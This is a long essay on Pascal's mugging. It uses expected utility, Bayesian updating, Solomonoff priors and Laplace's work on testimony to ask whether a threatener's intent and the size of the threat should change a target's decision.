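# Should belief in a threat depend on the intent of the person making it?

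## The mugger's demand and the question of intent

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks for something small and claims that something enormous depends on the answer. He is almost certainly lying, but the stakes he names are so large that even a minute chance he is telling the truth appears to justify giving him what he asks for, under the standard method of weighing a choice. The name alludes to Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that an infinite reward makes it prudent to believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists. Unlike the Wager, the mugging involves only finite quantities.

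Much of the writing on the case concerns the enormous number in it, but an ordinary victim would start by asking why the mugger is making the threat and what he will do if he doesn't get the money.

The original mugger appears in Yudkowsky's (2007) blog post *Pascal's Mugging*. He is a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. (In the film *The Matrix*, the everyday world is a computer simulation.) The carets are Knuth's up-arrow notation, in which each added arrow repeats the operation before it. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, the result is a tower of exponents, three to the power of three to the power of three and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it, and the mugger's number has four arrows.

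Yudkowsky was thinking about artificial intelligence. A person would laugh and walk on, taking the mugger for "just a philosopher out for a fast buck". A program that multiplies each payoff by its probability would not dismiss the threat this way unless someone built in that response, and Yudkowsky wanted to know what the response consists of.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into an offer. His mugger has forgotten his gun, so he proposes that Pascal hand over his wallet now and get back double its value tomorrow. Pascal refuses, even when the mugger raises the offer to ten times the value. He concedes that there may be one chance in a thousand that the man keeps his word, so the mugger offers two thousand times the value. Pascal reasonably replies that his wallet holds 10 livres, and that a man in an alley is much less likely to produce 20,000 livres than 100. The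 mugger then claims magical powers that can deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the probability that he has these powers at one in a quadrillion, and the probability that he has them and will also use them to keep any promise he makes tonight at one in ten quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected return is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

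Pascal's two figures together imply that a man with such powers would keep his word one time in ten, which is an estimate of intent. If Pascal had been much more suspicious and had said one in a million, the mugger would have had to promise 100,000 times as many days, which he could do just as easily. Discounting every promise by the same factor cannot protect Pascal from someone who is free to name any number.

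Whether the mugger makes a threat or an offer doesn't change the calculation, because avoided losses and gains count in the same way. It does change what the mugger must want in order to follow through. Bostrom's mugger must want to reward Pascal after getting the wallet, while Yudkowsky's must want to kill strangers after failing to get five dollars.

### Expected utility and evidence

Pascal gets into trouble because he chooses by expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much someone prefers an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to that outcome. The better act is the one with the higher expected utility.

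A shopkeeper finds a note under her door telling her to leave £20 in the flowerpot or have her window broken that night. A new window costs £500. Assume for now that the writer is either serious or joking. If he is serious, he will break the window if she refuses and leave it alone if she pays. If he is joking, he won't break it whatever she does. From what she knows of such notes, she thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that he is serious. Refusing then has an expected cost of £10, against £20 for paying, so she should refuse.

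Then she notices a brick beside the flowerpot. She estimates that a writer who meant the threat would leave a brick there six times in ten, and a joker one time in ten. Her prior, the probability she gave the hypothesis before seeing the brick, is 2 per cent. The ratio of the two figures, six to one, is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives the most convenient form of the calculation, in which multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds. Her prior odds of 1 to 49 become 6 to 49, a posterior probability of about 11 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls this step conditionalization, in which the new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability given the evidence. The expected cost of refusing is now about £55,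 so she should pay.

Easwaran (2011) points out in *Bayesianism II* that the term "likelihood" can mislead. In this setting, the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The brick has a probability of 60 per cent if the writer is in earnest, but this doesn't mean there is a 60 per cent probability that he is in earnest.

The general rule for a threat follows from the same sums. Call the person who makes the threat the threatener and the person who must answer it the target. Let D be the demand and H the threatened harm, both measured on the target's scale of value. A target who refuses can expect to lose H times the probability of harm after refusal. A target who pays loses D for certain, plus H times the probability of harm after payment. Paying is the better act when

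(probability of harm if she refuses − probability of harm if she pays) × H > D.

The bracketed term is the difference that paying makes. If the man making the threat can only be joking or serious, the term equals the probability that he is serious, so the shopkeeper needed only that number.

### Why the large number wins

The shopkeeper can take her 2 per cent from experience, but nobody has experience of powers from outside the Matrix, so a prior for them has to come from somewhere else. Ray Solomonoff proposed the standard candidate in 1964. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, explain it with a string of one hundred 1s. Fair coin flips would produce that string with a probability of about 10^-30, the same as any other string of that length, but most people would sooner suspect that some simple process had printed it. Solomonoff's prior formalises this suspicion.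 It treats an explanation as a computer program and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^-n, so each extra bit halves the weight. It is called a complexity prior because simpler explanations start with more probability. It gives some probability, however small, to every hypothesis that a computer could represent. People can only approximate it, because no general method can tell which programs ever halt.

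Program length measures how hard a world is to describe, which has little to do with how many people the world contains. Suppose each further arrow in the mugger's number adds ten bits to the description. The prior then falls by a factor of 1,024 for each arrow, while going from two arrows to three raises the number of victims from about 7.6 trillion to a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion layers high. Yudkowsky grants that "magic powers from outside the Matrix" is a far more complicated hypothesis than the English phrase suggests, and so starts with a far smaller probability. He imagines a probability written as a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible is long, and then a 1. Even multiplied by that fraction, 3^^^^3 is still, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

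Peter de Blanc, who had discussed a variant of the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved the point in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). The paper fixes an input and takes the largest output that any of the first x computable functions gives for it. As x grows, this sequence exceeds every computable function infinitely often. De Blanc uses it to build a series of hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities can shrink, so the sum that defines expected utility does not converge. For a computable utility function, the sum converges if and only if the function is bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how good or bad any outcome can be.

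A second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), concludes that expected utility gives an agent no way to choose among whole policies if it has a prior like Solomonoff's and an unbounded, computable utility function that depends only on what it perceives. De Blanc thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest repair. The essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that an agent that reached the bound would find every further action equally worthless, that nobody knows where to set the bound, and that the mugging still works if the bound is too high.

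De Blanc's result does not depend on anyone making a threat, because the expected utility sum already includes hypotheses with terrible outcomes. Considering the mugger's motives may show why his threat should not sway anyone, but the sum would still diverge.

### "He is lying"

Most people's first reply is that the mugger is obviously lying. Several of Yudkowsky's readers said so in the comments on his post. One pointed out that general rates of honesty do not apply to a man who opens with an outrageous claim and stands to profit if the listener believes it.

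One reader soon replied that even if a listener gives the threat only a one in √N chance of being true, where N is the number of lives, the expected number of deaths is still √N. Another found it very implausible that such a statement could be no evidence at all for what it asserts. Bostrom's mugger jokes about the same difficulty. When Pascal gives odds of "one in a quadrillion", the mugger congratulates him on his "ability to tell a liar from an honest man", though nobody's record at spotting liars comes close to one error in a quadrillion.

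A commenter suggested that the listener could choose a smaller probability, since anyone who can imagine 3^^^^3 can also imagine one divided by 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky replied that a probability has to come from some procedure, and that the usual procedure does not produce one nearly that small.

He does not want to pay either, and writes that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars. The disagreement is therefore about the reason for refusing. The man in the alley is surely lying, but that answer, as it stands, gives no probability and doesn't specify what he is lying about.

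### Genuine and fake threats

A threat is genuine if the person making it can do the harm, will do it if the target refuses, and will not do it if the target pays. A threat that fails any of these conditions is fake.

A diner who threatens to have a restaurant's licence revoked may be sincere, but the threat is fake because he has no say over licences. A father who tells his children to be quiet or he will turn the car round and cancel the holiday is able to do it, but he won't. A neighbour who demands £50 for not reporting a shed to the council, when he has already posted the complaint that morning, will not hold back even if he is paid.

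The neighbour's threat is fake because the harm does not depend on whether he is paid. The harm is still real, so "fake" here does not mean "harmless". The relevant intent therefore includes both what the threatener wants from making the threat and what he would do if the target paid or refused.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post said that the mugger might kill the people even if he gets his five dollars, or spare them even if he doesn't, and some readers concluded that these possibilities cancel out. Others replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and that there is no obvious reason to want to kill the victims only if the money arrives. Yudkowsky doubted that the possibilities would cancel. He argued that an agent that actually computes the two probabilities has no reason to find them exactly equal, and that with stakes of 3^^^^3, any difference between them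 would outweigh everything else in the decision. He added that if the difference favoured refusing, the agent's behaviour would be just as unreasonable.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, defend a version of the cancelling argument. In their continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, a stranger suggests that someone else in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing the mugger. Expected utility requires comparing the consequences of accepting and declining, and the mugger has mentioned one remote possibility but not the opposing ones. They argue that Pascal has no reason to assign a higher expected value to either set of remote possibilities. This is a reasonable response to Bostrom's case. Whether it also answers Yudkowsky depends on whether the mugger's word counts as evidence at all, because with numbers this large even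 a slight imbalance would decide the comparison.

### What "should intent matter?" can mean

Whether the threatener's intent should matter is really three questions, and they can have different answers.

The question of intent may be about how probable the harm is. Signs of what the note's writer wants are evidence, just as the brick is, and they count to the extent that people who would break the window show them more often than people who would not.

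It may instead be about what paying achieves. Suppose the shopkeeper still sees an 11 per cent chance of a broken window if she refuses, but learns that the writer enjoys breaking windows. She now thinks that 8 of those 11 percentage points come from the possibility that he would throw the brick even if she paid. The risk if she refuses is unchanged, but paying would remove only 3 points of it. That reduction is worth £15, less than the £20 he demands, so she should keep her money.

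Or it may be about the general policy. A writer who finds £20 in the flowerpot has a reason to come back, and £20 a week is £1,040 a year, more than the price of two windows. One of Yudkowsky's readers raised this early on: an agent known to heed such threats invites others to manipulate it. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* adds that the same mugger can repeat his offer until the agent is broke, and can ask for things much worse than money, such as help with bombing buildings. A warning, which reports a danger its maker does not control, need not carry this cost. (There is also a proposal, in *Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior*, to change the prior itself when the other party is trying to exploit the agent.)

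The policy question stays open even when the other two have clear answers. The shopkeeper could be certain that the writer is genuine and that paying £20 would save a £500 window tonight, and still be better off over the year by never paying, if her reputation for refusing keeps such writers away.

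## What the demand reveals about the person making it

The shopkeeper could assume that the writer of the note was able to break her window, since anyone can throw a brick. Pascal's mugger claims powers that nobody has ever seen, so his target has to estimate his ability separately from his intentions.

Let *a* be the probability that the threatener is able to do the harm. Let *r* be the probability that an able threatener does it if the target refuses, and *s* the probability that he does it if she pays. Assume for now that nobody else will do the same harm. The target then faces a probability of *a* × *r* if she refuses and *a* × *s* if she pays. The difference made by paying is *ar* − *as*, which is *a*(*r* − *s*), and paying is the better act only when

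*a*(*r* − *s*) × H > D.

The fake threats described earlier get low values from this formula for different reasons. The diner has no say over restaurant licences, so his *a* is zero. The father could cancel the holiday but never will, so his *r* is zero. The neighbour has already posted his complaint to the council, so *r* and *s* are both 1 and the difference between them is zero. The writer who enjoys breaking windows has an *a* close to 1, an *r* of 11 per cent and an *s* of 8 per cent, which is how the shopkeeper arrived at 3 points.

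Intent directly determines *r* and *s*, because they describe what the threatener would do. It doesn't directly affect *a*, since wanting to kill people does not give a man magic powers. But the target can't observe his powers. She sees only a man asking for five dollars, and she can ask what sort of being would do that. His apparent motives can therefore change her estimate of his ability.

The formula also limits how much a judgement of motive can matter. Since *r* − *s* can't exceed 1, even complete trust in the threatener can't raise the difference above *a*. Bostrom's Pascal thinks a man with magic powers would keep his word one time in ten, so proof of the mugger's perfect honesty would make the offer only ten times better.

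If the target distrusts the mugger enough that *r* − *s* is zero, no harm is large enough to justify paying. If *r* − *s* is negative, paying makes the harm more likely, and a larger H is a stronger reason to refuse. But if it is positive, however small, the mugger can make up for that by threatening a larger harm. Unless the size of the threat itself changes the probabilities, a target who wants to refuse every such threat because of the mugger's motives has to show that paying would not help at all.

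### Why someone with vast powers would want a wallet

In a footnote to their dialogue, Hiller and Hasan argue that the mugger's demand is evidence against his powers. Someone who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would seldom take a wallet in an alley, while people without powers do it fairly often. They express this with Bayes' rule. The probability that the mugger has powers, given that he is mugging Pascal, is the prior probability of powers times the probability that someone with powers would attempt such a mugging, divided by the total probability of the mugging, with or without powers.

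The footnote contains no figures, so suppose that the prior probability of powers is 10^-10, or one in ten billion, and that a being with powers would make such a demand in one meeting in a million, and an ordinary stranger in one meeting in ten thousand. The probability of meeting a being with powers who makes the demand is then 10^-10 × 10^-6 = 10^-16, and the probability of meeting an ordinary stranger who makes it is very nearly 10^-4. After the demand, the probability of powers is therefore about 10^-16 / 10^-4 = 10^-12, a hundred times lower than before.

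Hiller and Hasan conclude that, contrary to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest, the mugger's testimony should not make Pascal more confident that it is true. They apply the same reasoning to the Boss, a character the mugger describes as even more powerful than himself. They write that such a being would most likely have no need of "a trifle like Pascal's wallet".

The point also came up in the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*. One reader imagined a mugger who had robbed the same victim several times over minor things and had always kept his word. The reader thought this record should make his much larger threat at least slightly more probable. Another replied that he would sooner suspect a brain disease that causes compulsive lying than believe that a man with "reality-breaking powers" had nothing better to do than ask him for spare change. A third objected that the mugger's statement was still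 some evidence for the threat. Someone answered that it might be evidence against the threat, if a man with such powers would be less likely to say it than a man without them.

In the formula, the mugger's good record bears on *r* and *s*. It shows that he does what he says when he can, but it gives almost no information about *a*, because keeping a promise about a small robbery requires no magic. The argument about spare change is about *a*, so the two readers could both be right.

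The fall in *a* helps the target resist some threats, but not the largest ones. Suppose she takes the mugger to be perfectly reliable if he has the powers, so that *r* − *s* is 1. With *a* at 10^-10, she should pay five dollars to avert any harm that she values at more than $50 billion. With *a* at 10^-12, the threshold rises to $5 trillion. A threat of a $1 trillion loss would therefore have succeeded before the adjustment but would fail after it. A threat of 3^^^^3 deaths far exceeds both thresholds, so it would succeed either way.

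### Whether the demand counts for or against the threat

Another difficulty with the wallet argument is that the target needs the probability that the stranger has powers and will use them in a way that depends on her answer, not just the probability that the stranger has powers. The same demand can lower one of these probabilities and raise the other.

With the same figures, suppose that beings with powers demand wallets at one meeting in a million because one in a million of them is an extortionist who does it at every opportunity, while the rest never do. Before the stranger speaks, the probability that he has powers is 10^-10, and the probability that he is an extortionist with powers is 10^-16. After he speaks, both are about 10^-12, because a being with powers who is not an extortionist would not have made the demand. The demand has therefore lowered the probability that he has powers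 by a factor of 100, while raising the probability that he is an extortionist with powers by a factor of 10,000.

A person who means to do harm unless he is paid has to tell someone, or he won't be paid. Someone with a genuine threat is therefore much more likely to make a demand than a stranger picked at random, even if powerful beings hardly ever make them. The mugger's demand gives his target a reason to connect her five dollars with someone's death, which she had no particular reason to do before he spoke, though the reason may be an extremely poor one.

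So the footnote is persuasive about the powers, but it does not show that the demand weakens the case for paying. That would require the demand to be no more likely to come from a genuine threatener than from anyone else, which is hard to believe for the reason just given.

It doesn't follow that the target should pay. A powerful being who was joking, or who wanted to see how she would respond, would also have to make the demand, so the probability of such a being rises by the same factor. Her decision now depends on how the remaining 10^-12 divides between beings who would do as they say and beings who would do something else, which is a question about *r* − *s*.

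### What a non-human's word is worth

Readers of Yudkowsky's post replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, which amounts to claiming that *r* is greater than *s*. The claim is true if people who threaten harm carry it out even slightly more often after a refusal than after a payment. It doesn't require people in general, or the mugger in particular, to be honest.

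Another commenter objected that the mugger does not claim to be a person in the ordinary sense. If he really has powers from outside the Matrix, what people usually do may not help predict what he will do. This makes *r* and *s* hard for the target to estimate, because they describe the threatener assuming he can do the harm. She can ignore the overwhelmingly likely case in which he is an ordinary liar, since *a* already covers it. She has to guess how a being with such powers would behave, but everything she knows about motives comes from creatures who lack them.

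The reply was that he would still be a person in the sense of a thinking being. Thinking beings are a wider class than humans, so one would expect a weaker connection between their words and deeds, but still some. Another reader said that the being might be threatening people just to test them. If so, it might do nothing regardless of the target's answer, which would make *r* and *s* equal. It might also punish those who gave in. One commenter thought the most plausible setting for such a mugging was a test of whether the people in a simulation make coherent expected utility calculations, with the simulation shut down if they fail. He did not say which answer would count as failing.

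Suppose the target thinks there is a 1% chance that the being's promises and threats work like a human's, and that a human with the means would carry out such a threat 50% of the time after a refusal and 10% of the time after a payment. This possibility adds (0.5 − 0.1) × 0.01, or 0.004, to *r* − *s*. She has no idea what the being would do in the other 99% of cases. If she treats those cases as neutral, with the harm equally likely whether she pays or refuses, *r* − *s* remains 0.004. Beings that test people and punish payment would lower this figure, but they would give her a reason to refuse only if she thought they were common enough to cancel the whole 0.004.

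These guesses are very rough, and a sensible person might give quite different ones. The 0.5 may well be too high, since it is unclear why anyone would bother to act after a refusal, but that is a separate problem. Even so, the argument that non-human motives are unreadable only brings *r* − *s* closer to zero and doesn't by itself make it zero. A mugger who can name any number he likes can offset the reduction by naming a larger one.

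### Many muggers

In their main argument, Hiller and Hasan reject the assumption in the formula above that nothing else important depends on the target's answer. They model the argument on the "many gods" objection to Pascal's Wager, which holds that for any god who rewards belief, we can imagine another who rewards disbelief. Yudkowsky accepts this objection to the Wager and gives the example of a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to Heaven. He thinks it works there because the rewards are infinite and all infinities of this sort are the same size, but he doesn't think it carries over to finite numbers, which can differ.

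Hiller and Hasan think it does carry over, because the other people in the alley could equally reward Pascal for refusing. Their Pascal calls a possibility "decision-theoretically salient" once someone has taken it into account in a decision, even if they never thought of it individually. The mugger's trick is to make only the remote possibilities that favor him salient.

Pascal first tries to defend the symmetry by claiming that all stories that break the laws of nature have about the same minimal probability. The mugger objects that some of these stories are combinations of others, and a combination has to be less likely than its parts. The stranger who has come to Pascal's aid agrees. He argues more carefully that each unlikely outcome of paying matches an outcome of refusing with the same probability and value, so Pascal can pair them off and ignore them all. For example, the wallet might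 grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if he takes it home, but it is just as likely to grow wings and land in Pascal's sink if Pascal keeps it.

This is different from ignoring small probabilities because they are small, which Hiller and Hasan consider irrational. Their Pascal won't go for a frivolous drive, because the emissions have a small chance of making the world worse and an even smaller chance of making it better. He also steps away from the mugger, who might knock him out at any of a huge number of instants, each with a vanishingly small probability. The mugger asks why Pascal doesn't ignore these instants one by one. The stranger answers that stepping back reduces the danger at every one of them. Moving away doesn't make any opposing set of blows more likely, so nothing cancels out that reduction.

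*Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a user called Sanjay, proposes a similar test. If an argument for doing something supports an incompatible action equally well, he treats it as a Pascal's mugging and ignores it. He counters the mugger with an unseen "anti-mugger" who will reward Pascal for refusing.

His most useful example concerns a danger quite likely to be real. Cassie has made a hundred detailed predictions, all correct, and now predicts that her country will probably explode. The only remedy is for every able-bodied adult to stamp the correct foot at the same time. Nobody knows which foot that is, and stamping the wrong one could destroy the country at once. A politician starts a movement for the left foot. Sanjay says that people should ignore the politician, since stamping the left foot is as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent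 it. They might do better to ask Cassie which foot to stamp.

Cassie is almost certainly right about the danger, but the left foot is still a bad recommendation because nothing favours it over the right. Hiller and Hasan say the same of paying the mugger. But the mugger has told Pascal what to do, as if someone in the crowd had shouted "left", and whether such an instruction is any use depends on who gives it.

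### Does the mugger's word break the tie?

The mugger makes this protest. He says that he is standing in front of Pascal and has given his word, while the generous friends are only idle speculation. Pascal replies that he thinks little of the mugger's honesty, and that the reward seems just as likely to him whether or not he hands over the wallet. The stranger allows that some of the possibilities might be objectively more likely than others, but not in any way Pascal could know.

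The comments on *Pascal's Mugging* contain the same disagreement in a simpler form. One reader observed that typing the letters QWERTYUIOP might cause a near-infinity of deaths in the world that runs our simulation. Nobody avoids typing them, because it might just as easily save the same number of lives. Another reader agreed about the letters but thought the mugger was different, since his threat is "a shred of Bayesian evidence" and there is none about the keyboard. When someone suggested that this evidence might be weak enough to make the problem much less serious, Yudkowsky answered, "Nothing could possibly be that weak."

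He was thinking of a program that computes both probabilities from Solomonoff's prior, and there is no reason for the results to be equal. He points out that with 3^^^^3 lives at stake, a difference of 2 to the power of minus a googolplex would determine the program's choice. (A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.) One of his readers argued that the reversed hypothesis has the same complexity as the original and the same evidence in its favour, so the two must cancel exactly. This is plausible for QWERTYUIOP but much less so for a threat, because "he will do what he said" and "he will do the opposite of what he said" do not fit equally well with what we know about speech.

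Bostrom's figures illustrate how exact the balance needs to be. The mugger's offer has an expected return of 100 happy days, and the wallet is worth one. Pascal should therefore keep the wallet as long as the neglected possibilities that favour refusing are worth at least 99 days, which means the two sides can differ by 1 per cent without changing what he should do. If the mugger promises a thousand times as much, and the rewards imagined on the other side grow to match, the two sides can differ by only one part in 100,000. With 3^^^^3 at stake, the permitted difference is too small for anyone to write out as a decimal.

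The mugger's joke about the flying wallet is more damaging than it looks. He says that Pascal's sink is probably bigger than his own, because business has been slow. The wallet is more likely to land in a bigger sink. The stranger dismisses this by saying that everything evens out in total. That may be true to within 1 per cent, but he gives no reason to think it is exactly true.

The pairing itself also has a problem. If there may be silent strangers who would reward Pascal for refusing, there may also be silent strangers who would reward him for paying, and he has no evidence about either group. It is natural to pair these groups with each other, which leaves the mugger, the only one who has spoken, without a counterpart. Hiller and Hasan could pair him with his opposite, a mugger who says the same words but rewards only those who refuse. But these two muggers are equally likely only if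 what the mugger says has no connection to what he plans to do.

A commenter on *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?* gives a reason to doubt that. Some philosophers hold that testimony is a basic source of evidence, so that a person's saying something is always some reason, possibly a very small one, to believe it. They may well be wrong, but a target who gives them any chance of being right should trust what someone has actually told her slightly more than testimony she has made up, and under standard decision theory she should then hand over the money. Another reader of the post pointed out that an ordinary gunman might be planning to shoot only those who give him their wallets. Nobody acts on this possibility, because he is much more likely to be planning to shoot those who refuse.

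One defender of Sanjay's test replied that the gunman is a poor comparison, since no opposing story is nearly as plausible as the gunman's threat. He also thought the case for refusing rested on more than an imaginary anti-mugger. If someone really can break the laws of physics to produce unlimited happiness, giving a stranger one's wallet is an unlikely way to bring it about, and the money and time might be better spent looking for another way. The first reader answered that the mugger can always name a number large enough to outweigh the alternatives. This assumes the alternatives have a fixed value, which the defender denied, and the two did not settle the matter.

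It is hard to believe that anyone could judge such small probabilities precisely enough to compare them. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend, Arnauld, who advises Pascal to allow for the possibility that he is mistaken about his own expected utilities. That is good advice for someone who has just compared two probabilities of around one in ten quadrillion. It also counts against the claim that the two are exactly equal, because that judgement is just as precise.

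The many muggers argument therefore gives Pascal good grounds for refusing Bostrom's mugger at the price first offered, where the reasons for and against paying need only roughly balance. Against a threat of 3^^^^3 deaths they must balance perfectly, and the fact that the mugger made the threat is a reason to expect a slight imbalance. The imbalance need not favour paying, since a being who punished people for paying would have made the same threat. But our only evidence about how threats relate to actions comes from human beings, and with them a refusal makes the harm more likely.

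## What the size of the threat reveals

The mugger can choose any number for his threat. A larger number raises the stakes, but it may also be a sign that he made the threat up, since a huge harm is as easy to invent as a small one. The target needs to know whether the harm grows faster than her reasons for doubting him as he names larger numbers.

### A witness with something to gain

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked through a version of this problem in the early nineteenth century, in the chapter on testimony in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English edition 1902). Somebody draws one ticket from an urn of 1,000 numbered tickets, and a witness who lies one time in ten announces that it was number 79. The probability that the ticket was number 79 and the witness told the truth is 1/1,000 × 9/10, or 9 in 10,000. The probability that a different ticket was drawn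 and the witness lied, and happened to choose 79 from the 999 false numbers, is 999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/999, or 1 in 10,000. The announcement is nine times as likely to be true as false, so there is now a 90 per cent probability that the ticket was number 79. Its initial probability of one in a thousand doesn't matter, because a liar was just as unlikely to choose that number.

Now suppose the witness has a large stake on number 79 and will benefit if people think it came up. Laplace assumes that he names it in one lie out of nine. This raises the probability of a false announcement of 79 to 111 in 10,000 and lowers the probability that 79 was drawn to 9/120, or 7.5 per cent. The same interest would make the witness more eager to announce 79 if it really came up, but even if he always did so, the probability that it was drawn would rise only to 10/121, about 8.3 per cent.

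Laplace then turns to Pascal's Wager, in a version by a mathematician named Craig. Witnesses say that God has promised an infinity of happy lives to anyone who does as they prescribe. Laplace compares them to a witness who announces the highest ticket in the urn and has a great interest in announcing it. Let the urn hold N tickets, and let a liar name the highest one half the time. A true announcement of the highest ticket then has a probability of 0.9/N, and a false one has a probability of 0.05(N − 1)/N. The probability that the announcement is true is

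0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05(N − 1)).

With 1,000 tickets this is about 1.8 per cent, and for large N it is roughly 18/N. Laplace gives a simpler upper limit of 1/(1 + ½Nq), where q is the probability that the witness lies. For 1,000 tickets his limit is 1/51, just under 2 per cent.

If each ticket is worth as many happy lives as the number on it, the highest is worth N lives. Its expected value after the announcement is about N × 18/N, or 18 lives, however large N is. As Laplace puts it, "infinity would disappear from the product", so the witness can't raise the expected value of his promise by adding zeros to it. Eighteen happy lives would still be well worth having, but the figure is that high only because this witness tells the truth nine times in ten. If he told the truth one time in a million, the promise would be worth about two millionths of a life.

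The assumption that a liar names the highest ticket half the time is a guess. In his more technical *De la probabilité des témoignages* (1820), Laplace admits that a witness's particular motives would be very difficult to put into a formula. But a different guess would change only the constant. If a liar named the highest ticket one time in ten, the probability would be roughly 90/N instead of 18/N.

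A lie can also be predictable without any motive. In another of Laplace's examples, an urn holds 999 black balls and one white ball, and the witness says a white ball was drawn. A liar who has seen a black ball can only say white, so a false report of white is 111 times as likely as a true one, and the probability that the ball is white is below 1 per cent. Motive matters in the ticket examples because it makes one lie more likely than the others.

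Even the witness with the great interest raises the probability of the highest ticket from 0.1 to 1.8 per cent by announcing it. An announcement makes its own claim less probable only if the witness is more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true. Laplace gives an example with two tickets and a witness who tells the truth four times in ten. When the witness announces number 1, its probability falls from 50 to 40 per cent.

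### Naming the probability first

Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, replies to Bostrom by describing some games. In the simplest, two players each name a number and the higher number wins, so nobody would want to go first. In another, the first player names *n*, the second names *m*, and the second wins if *m* × 1/*n* is greater than 1. This is effectively the same game, since the second player wins by naming the higher number. Baumann argues that Bostrom's Pascal is playing a third version, because he states the probability that the mugger will keep his promise, whatever it is, before the mugger says what he is promising.

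The blog post *Pascal's mugging and the order of quantification* makes the same point about threats. The mugger claims that however small the probability, some harm is large enough to outweigh it. But the probability should depend on the harm, so the target can't set it until she knows the harm.

Pascal began this way, when he thought a payment of 20,000 livres much less likely than one of 100. He could reason the same way about happy days. Suppose an honest being with magic powers would offer exactly 1,000 quadrillion days one time in a thousand, while a fraud would offer that number half the time. On hearing the figure, Pascal should divide the odds that the offer is genuine by 500. Its expected return then falls from 100 happy days to a fifth of a day, which is less than the one day his wallet is worth.

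*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010) objects that the mugger would use the same means, magic, to produce a reward of any size. Someone who promises ordinary money has to find it, and 20,000 livres are harder to find than 100. With the mugger, the main doubt is whether he has any magic, and a larger promise adds little to that doubt.

A reader of the post argued that the probability of the mugger keeping a promise must depend on what he promises. Suppose you put that probability at one in 10^30 for any promise, and he then promises to do an easy card trick. You would now put it at about 80 per cent. The reply, which seems right, was that he would do the trick in the ordinary way, and that the probability of his doing it by magic is as small as ever. Small promises are more credible because he can keep them without magic. The card trick gives no reason to think that the probability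 keeps falling as the promise grows beyond what he could do without magic.

A similar dispute arises about money. Anyone who could give a stranger a trillion dollars could probably give him two trillion, so doubling the offer should not halve the probability of payment. One can reply by citing base rates. At the time of one such discussion, six people in the world had more than $100 billion and only one had more than $200 billion. A stranger would then be a sixth as likely to be able to pay the larger sum, so doubling the offer would cut its expected value to a third. This is a good reply if the money has to come from somebody's fortune. But figures on wealth don't apply to a being who can create money from nothing, and nobody has data on how many such beings could create one trillion dollars but not two.

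### Large numbers as a sign of fraud

In an October 2007 comment on *Pascal's Mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that the argument's weak point might be the link between what people claim and what they can do. Other readers had proposed giving a low prior to any world in which a great many people get hurt. Hanson thought it more promising to assume that such worlds have "a low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to effect". On that assumption, vast numbers of people may be in danger somewhere, but a stranger's claim to control their fate would be very little evidence that he does.

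A more ambitious argument uses the mugger's motives to explain why the link is weak, and tries to show that with large enough numbers it reverses. It has four steps:

1. The greater the harm he threatens, the more likely it is that the mugger is trying to name a bigger threat than any competitor would.
2. As the harm grows, the probability that he is doing this approaches 1.
3. As that probability approaches 1, the probability that his threat is true approaches 0.
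4. When the number is large enough, it becomes more likely that paying him will cause the harm than that refusing will.

One argument is that if large numbers worked, muggers would compete to name the largest. A mugger might turn up with a huge stack of paper on which a computer has spent ten years printing a single tower of exponents. He evidently cares about having a big number, and it is hard to believe that he also has that many victims. According to this argument, the target should think the harm less likely after seeing the printout than if nobody had mentioned the harm at all.

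One reader of *Pascal's Mugging* pointed out that people with real powers would also have a reason to exaggerate. Someone who could destroy a vast population with less effort than it takes to earn five dollars might as well claim ten or a hundred times as many victims and ask for six dollars, or ten. Another reader answered that a liar can make up any number, so he would have no reason to stop at a factor of ten, and that a being who really could kill 3^^^3 people wouldn't need to lie to name a large enough number. But if powerful beings exaggerate at all, a huge number does less to distinguish them from frauds, though the real harm may then be smaller than they claim.

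### How far suspicion can lower the odds

The first three steps are plausible if they mean only that the probability keeps falling as the number rises. But they don't specify how quickly it falls, and the expected harm can grow without limit even as the probability approaches zero.

In Laplace's urn, the probability that the announcement is true falls quickly enough because every ticket has the same chance of being drawn, 1/N. If the urn holds ten times as many tickets, an honest witness will announce the highest one a tenth as often, while a liar will still name it half the time. The probability therefore falls about as fast as the number grows.

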